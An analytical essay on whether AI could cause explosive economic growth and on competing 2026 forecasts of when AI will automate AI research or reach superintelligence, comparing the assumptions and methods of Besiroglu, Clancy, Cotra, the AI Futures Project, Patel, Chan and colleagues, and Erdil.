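A few tasks that aren't automated therefore don't rule out explosive growth. If people still do 10% of tasks, average growth exceeds 30% a year when the transition takes ten years, but not when it takes thirty. The larger gain is an upper limit because not all capital and workers can switch to other tasks. For example, not every programmer can do an electrician's job. A higher elasticity of substitution between tasks would raise all these figures. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure substitution between labour and capital in general, which can be easier than substitution between tasks because machines can take over whole tasks.

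### Where Clancy and Besiroglu part

In their debate, Besiroglu and Clancy both assume AI that can do most or all of what people do, and both expect it to raise growth. They disagree about how likely that growth is to be explosive, which they define as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Ten years of growth at 20% a year would expand the economy about as much as ninety years at the old rate of about 2%. Besiroglu gives explosive growth a 65% chance, while Clancy gives it 10–20%.

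The main disagreement is about how fast and how fully AI will take over tasks. Besiroglu argues that past automation needed engineers to design a new machine for each small part of a job, and often to reorganise everything around it. He thinks one AI system could take over many tasks at once, and that companies can improve it by buying more compute. He expects only a few decades between having enough compute to automate the first 20% of tasks and having enough for 90%.

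Clancy thinks "a billion little bottlenecks" would together probably prevent explosive growth, though he doesn't think any one of them would do so alone. Crops take time to grow and diseases to progress. Many jobs leave no written record to learn from, so a robot may have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Drugs need clinical trials, buildings need permits and lawyers need licences. Some of the extra intelligence would also go into contests where the gains cancel out, as when two rival advertisers both use better AI.

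Besiroglu replies that companies would pay to shorten the delays. They could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, or replace some experiments with simulations. Running tests in parallel helps much less when the result of each test determines what to try next, as in a sequence of drug trials.

Besiroglu also argues that bottlenecks would block explosive growth only if AI could never do a large share of tasks, perhaps 25% or more. Otherwise, he says, output could rise 10- to 100-fold. If the share is 25%, output rises 7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and 16-fold with 0.5, so his range is somewhat optimistic when the elasticity is low. His argument is stronger if the share is 10%.

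Clancy and Besiroglu also disagree about how far to trust economic models. Clancy accepts that the models point to faster growth, but he doubts their numbers outside the conditions economists built them for. A simplification that is harmless at 2% growth might matter a great deal at 20%. Besiroglu answers that growth has accelerated this much before, and that several East Asian economies grew by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy existing technology, so their growth is better evidence that a society can cope with such rates than that new ideas can sustain them.

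Later writers disagree in the same way. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and people in AI to the weak-link assumption. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that even the fastest scenario in the Jones and Tonetti paper, with growth of 13% by 2040, starts automation too late, and expects growth of at least 30% by then.

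### Better AI and a bigger economy

AI progress and economic growth can each accelerate without the other. A typical desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones uses this comparison in *AI and Our Economic Future* to explain why weak links would probably slow an acceleration, though he still considers one "distinctly possible".

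Software is the field where AI has improved most visibly, but it makes up only about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that infinite productivity in everything software does now would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 6% at 0.75. The calculation leaves out new uses for cheap software, including the automation of other industries, so it is a poor forecast of AI's total effect. But it shows how models could become far better at programming while national output hardly changed.

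Falling prices widen the gap further. Clancy points out that if AI makes a service much cheaper and people don't want much more of it, the service becomes a smaller part of the economy. This happened to farming. Once machines made food plentiful, further gains on farms added little to total growth because people spent most of their money on other things.

Imas originally found in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains in studies of individual workers and firms didn't appear in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the national figures, he wrote that they were starting to show signs of AI, though he didn't consider this settled. By then, the ECI had been rising at its faster pace for almost two years.

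The lag could also end abruptly. If the tasks left to people hold back everything else, AI can improve for years with little effect on output, and then growth can jump when AI takes over the last few. Past growth figures would be little help in predicting the jump. Jones and Tonetti simulated three versions of an economy that continues the historical pattern. In one, AI eventually does every task and growth explodes. In another, people always keep 3% of tasks and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

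## How forecasts for the next ten years use these arguments

Published forecasts of when AI will match or overtake people range from within a year to about two decades. Forecasters disagree about whether the recent speed-up will reinforce itself and what could hold it back, and they are also predicting different things.

Cotra writes about superintelligence without tying it to a particular test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best people at virtually every task, so it could do all white-collar work. Patel (2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean something similar in *The avalanche that hit math is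 coming for AI development*. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks when AI will actually do all remote work, which also requires enough chips to run it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe what could happen after AI takes over AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| Forecast | METR's findings already out? | Milestone | Date or chance |
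|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, November 2026 | Yes | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Yes | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Yes | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Yes | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | No | AI progress at ten times the pace | About 1.5 years, given full automation of AI research |
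| Erdil, April 2025 | No | Full automation of remote work | About 2045, with a 30% chance by 2035 |

### Two years of a four-month doubling

A small change in the growth rate can make a large difference within two years. Suppose the longest time horizon is 16 hours today and the next doubling takes four months. On the constant path, every later doubling also takes four months. On the rising path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and on the slowing path, each takes 10% more.

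| Path | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Reaches 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 47 hours | 167 hours | 6,640 hours | Month 21 |
| Constant | 45 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours | Month 28 |
| Slowing | 44 hours | 108 hours | 488 hours | Month 38 |

After six months the paths are about 5% apart, a difference too small to detect given that METR's interval for a single model has run from 5 to 66 hours. After two years, the rising path is almost 14 times as high as the slowing one. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, the formula would reach infinity in month 20.

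The dates in the last column are much closer together than the hours. A difference of seventeen months can't explain the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2045, so the forecasters must also disagree about how capable AI has to be to do the job, or about whether time horizons measure the right thing.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra's one-year date comes from extrapolating a feedback loop. If AI already lets researchers do a year's work in a month, they will build better models sooner, and those models will speed up their work further. She calls this extrapolation naive, and she hadn't seen the unredacted METR report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she also agrees that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

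The weakest step is the inference that a speed-up in research will itself grow. As easy ideas run out, researchers need more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift from AI had doubled in a few months. That could be enough for the acceleration to compound or too little to sustain it, depending on the returns to research.

Slow bottlenecks hardly affect a forecast this short, because a shortage of power stations in 2029 can't stop something that happens in 2027. METR tentatively found no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, the same period that Cotra's extrapolation covers.

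### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

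METR's report was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
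| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first method includes no further speed-up from automation but still gives 2027. So this forecast depends less on compounding than Cotra's does, and more on how fast progress is now and how close current models are to good research taste. Compounding matters more for the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts at everything.

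The rough agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their input, which comes from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself. The February date is the least reliable. Discarding the runs that don't match the new evidence is sensible if the rest of the model is sound, but that evidence had only a 4% chance under the model, which is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the problem but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

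The third method's forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. According to GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 90% around September 2027, while an S-curve reaches it around January 2027. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tasks will be the hardest to automate.

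Zvi also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam's objection that AI performance on real work lags benchmark performance is strongest against forecasts that treat a time horizon as a measure of useful work. It is weaker against the first method in the table, which is about research taste.

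### Patel's argument from mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He changed his view partly because of METR's findings, but progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 they were answering questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

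Toby Ord objects that these systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this for mathematics, where understanding is the goal. He says AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and that a persistent search through ideas from neighbouring fields can find such changes without new theory. For example, he says researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier because they already knew about attention, its central component.

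This is a good argument that AI can contribute a lot without research taste. But a computer can check a proof with little compute, whereas testing a new training method may take a large training run. Patel's comparison therefore does not show how much the need for experiments, the constraint Erdil emphasises, would slow the search.

### What full automation would bring

The September paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. (Cunningham and colleagues use the same term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is a far stronger claim.)

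Their argument starts from the small number of people who work on the most advanced models, only a few thousand. According to a Chinese press account, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper estimates that a leading company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if such AI cost about as much to run as current frontier models. With returns to research effort (r) of about 1.2 to 1.9, progress could then speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

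Those figures assume full automation and returns that stay as high as in the past. In the equation for research returns, the result is very sensitive to r. Suppose software efficiency initially triples every year, doubling research labour doubles the rate of progress, and experiments are no constraint. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after 1.7 years if r is 1.9, after 4.9 years if r is 1.2, and after more than 12 years if r is 1.07, Tadepalli's baseline. A sudden influx of millions of AI researchers could shorten all three times, but even then the 1.5-year figure is at the favourable end of the published estimates.

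According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They report that some experts expect full automation of AI research within the next few years, but they do not present the five-week figure as a prediction for 2028.

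### Erdil's slower case

Erdil estimates that the world's remote jobs pay about $20 trillion a year, and he treats remote work as automated once revenue from AI reaches that level. Extending Nvidia's sales growth without any slowdown puts that point seven or eight years after April 2025. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then doubled at most twice more, after inflation, over the next 25 years.

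In his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate. The assumed slowdown is therefore the main reason the forecast is two decades rather than one.

A second calculation compares the computing power of AI chips with that of human brains. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, all human brains together perform about 10^25. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips provided less than a thousandth of that. Erdil projects that by about 2045, spending of $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the computing power of all human brains. He considers this a natural point for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance. The threshold is high for remote work alone, however, because most people don't do remote jobs.

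Later events have been mixed for his premises:

- **Revenue would slow.** Revenue at the leading AI companies has since overtaken the figures in *AI 2027*, a much faster scenario. That counts against an early slowdown, but says little about the 2030s.
- **Agents would need a lot of compute.** This looks right. Patel reports that OpenAI's heaviest users went from about $1,000 worth of agents a day in early summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August.
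- **AI research would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general.** Anthropic's 26% suggests that research may go first, though people still set the direction.
- **Algorithmic progress would not speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy.** If METR is right about Anthropic, this has already failed.

The last premise matters most because it is why Erdil expects feedback to arrive late. He gave about a 10% chance of a software explosion within a decade, meaning that algorithmic progress would run at ten times its normal pace for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. A doubling of the pace is far short of that, so his broader argument, that the need for experiments and real-world data would stop such an explosion, could still hold.

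### How little history decides

The record of farming and industry has almost no influence on these dates. None of the AI Futures Project's listed methods uses long-run economic data, and Chan and colleagues take their figures for returns from AI research. Erdil uses history mainly as a reason to expect a slowdown, although he thinks explosive growth is plausible once AI has automated much of the economy.

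*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses the Industrial Revolution as a comparison for the size of AI's impact over a decade. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls the reasoning behind that comparison thin. Even if the comparison is fair, it doesn't help to choose between 2027 and 2045.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts superintelligence about a year later, with wide uncertainty. Many readers missed that 2027 was the most likely single year, not the median.

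The AI Futures Project's dates then moved a long way in both directions. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Marcus had already taken an earlier postponement as proof that the 2027 date was never sound. In August 2026 the group said its timelines had shortened only slightly, but three months later it was again forecasting a superhuman researcher in 2027. The milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but a forecast that moves by years within a year can't be very precise.

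Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI had given research only 17% of the predicted uplift. By November, however, they judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either that acceleration rose very quickly in 2026, or one of the two estimates of it was badly wrong.

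Other forecasters also underestimated progress in 2026. In August 2025, forecasters gave an 8 to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. If Anthropic's capability index tracks effective compute, the company's growth rate has already doubled, which is a good part of the way to tripling with years left. This doesn't settle the question, because the estimate covers one company and the comparison across all developers gives a factor of only 1.4.

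Anthropic probably erred in the other direction when it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true. This judgment will probably prove right, since AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers in autumn 2026.

Cotra's model of AI timelines originally pointed to human-level AI in about 2050, and an update moved that to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. She placed third of more than 400 people in a 2025 forecasting survey, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. That short-range record is a reason to take her reading of current evidence seriously, but it is weaker support for a one-year extrapolation to superintelligence, because no forecaster has a track record on such an event.
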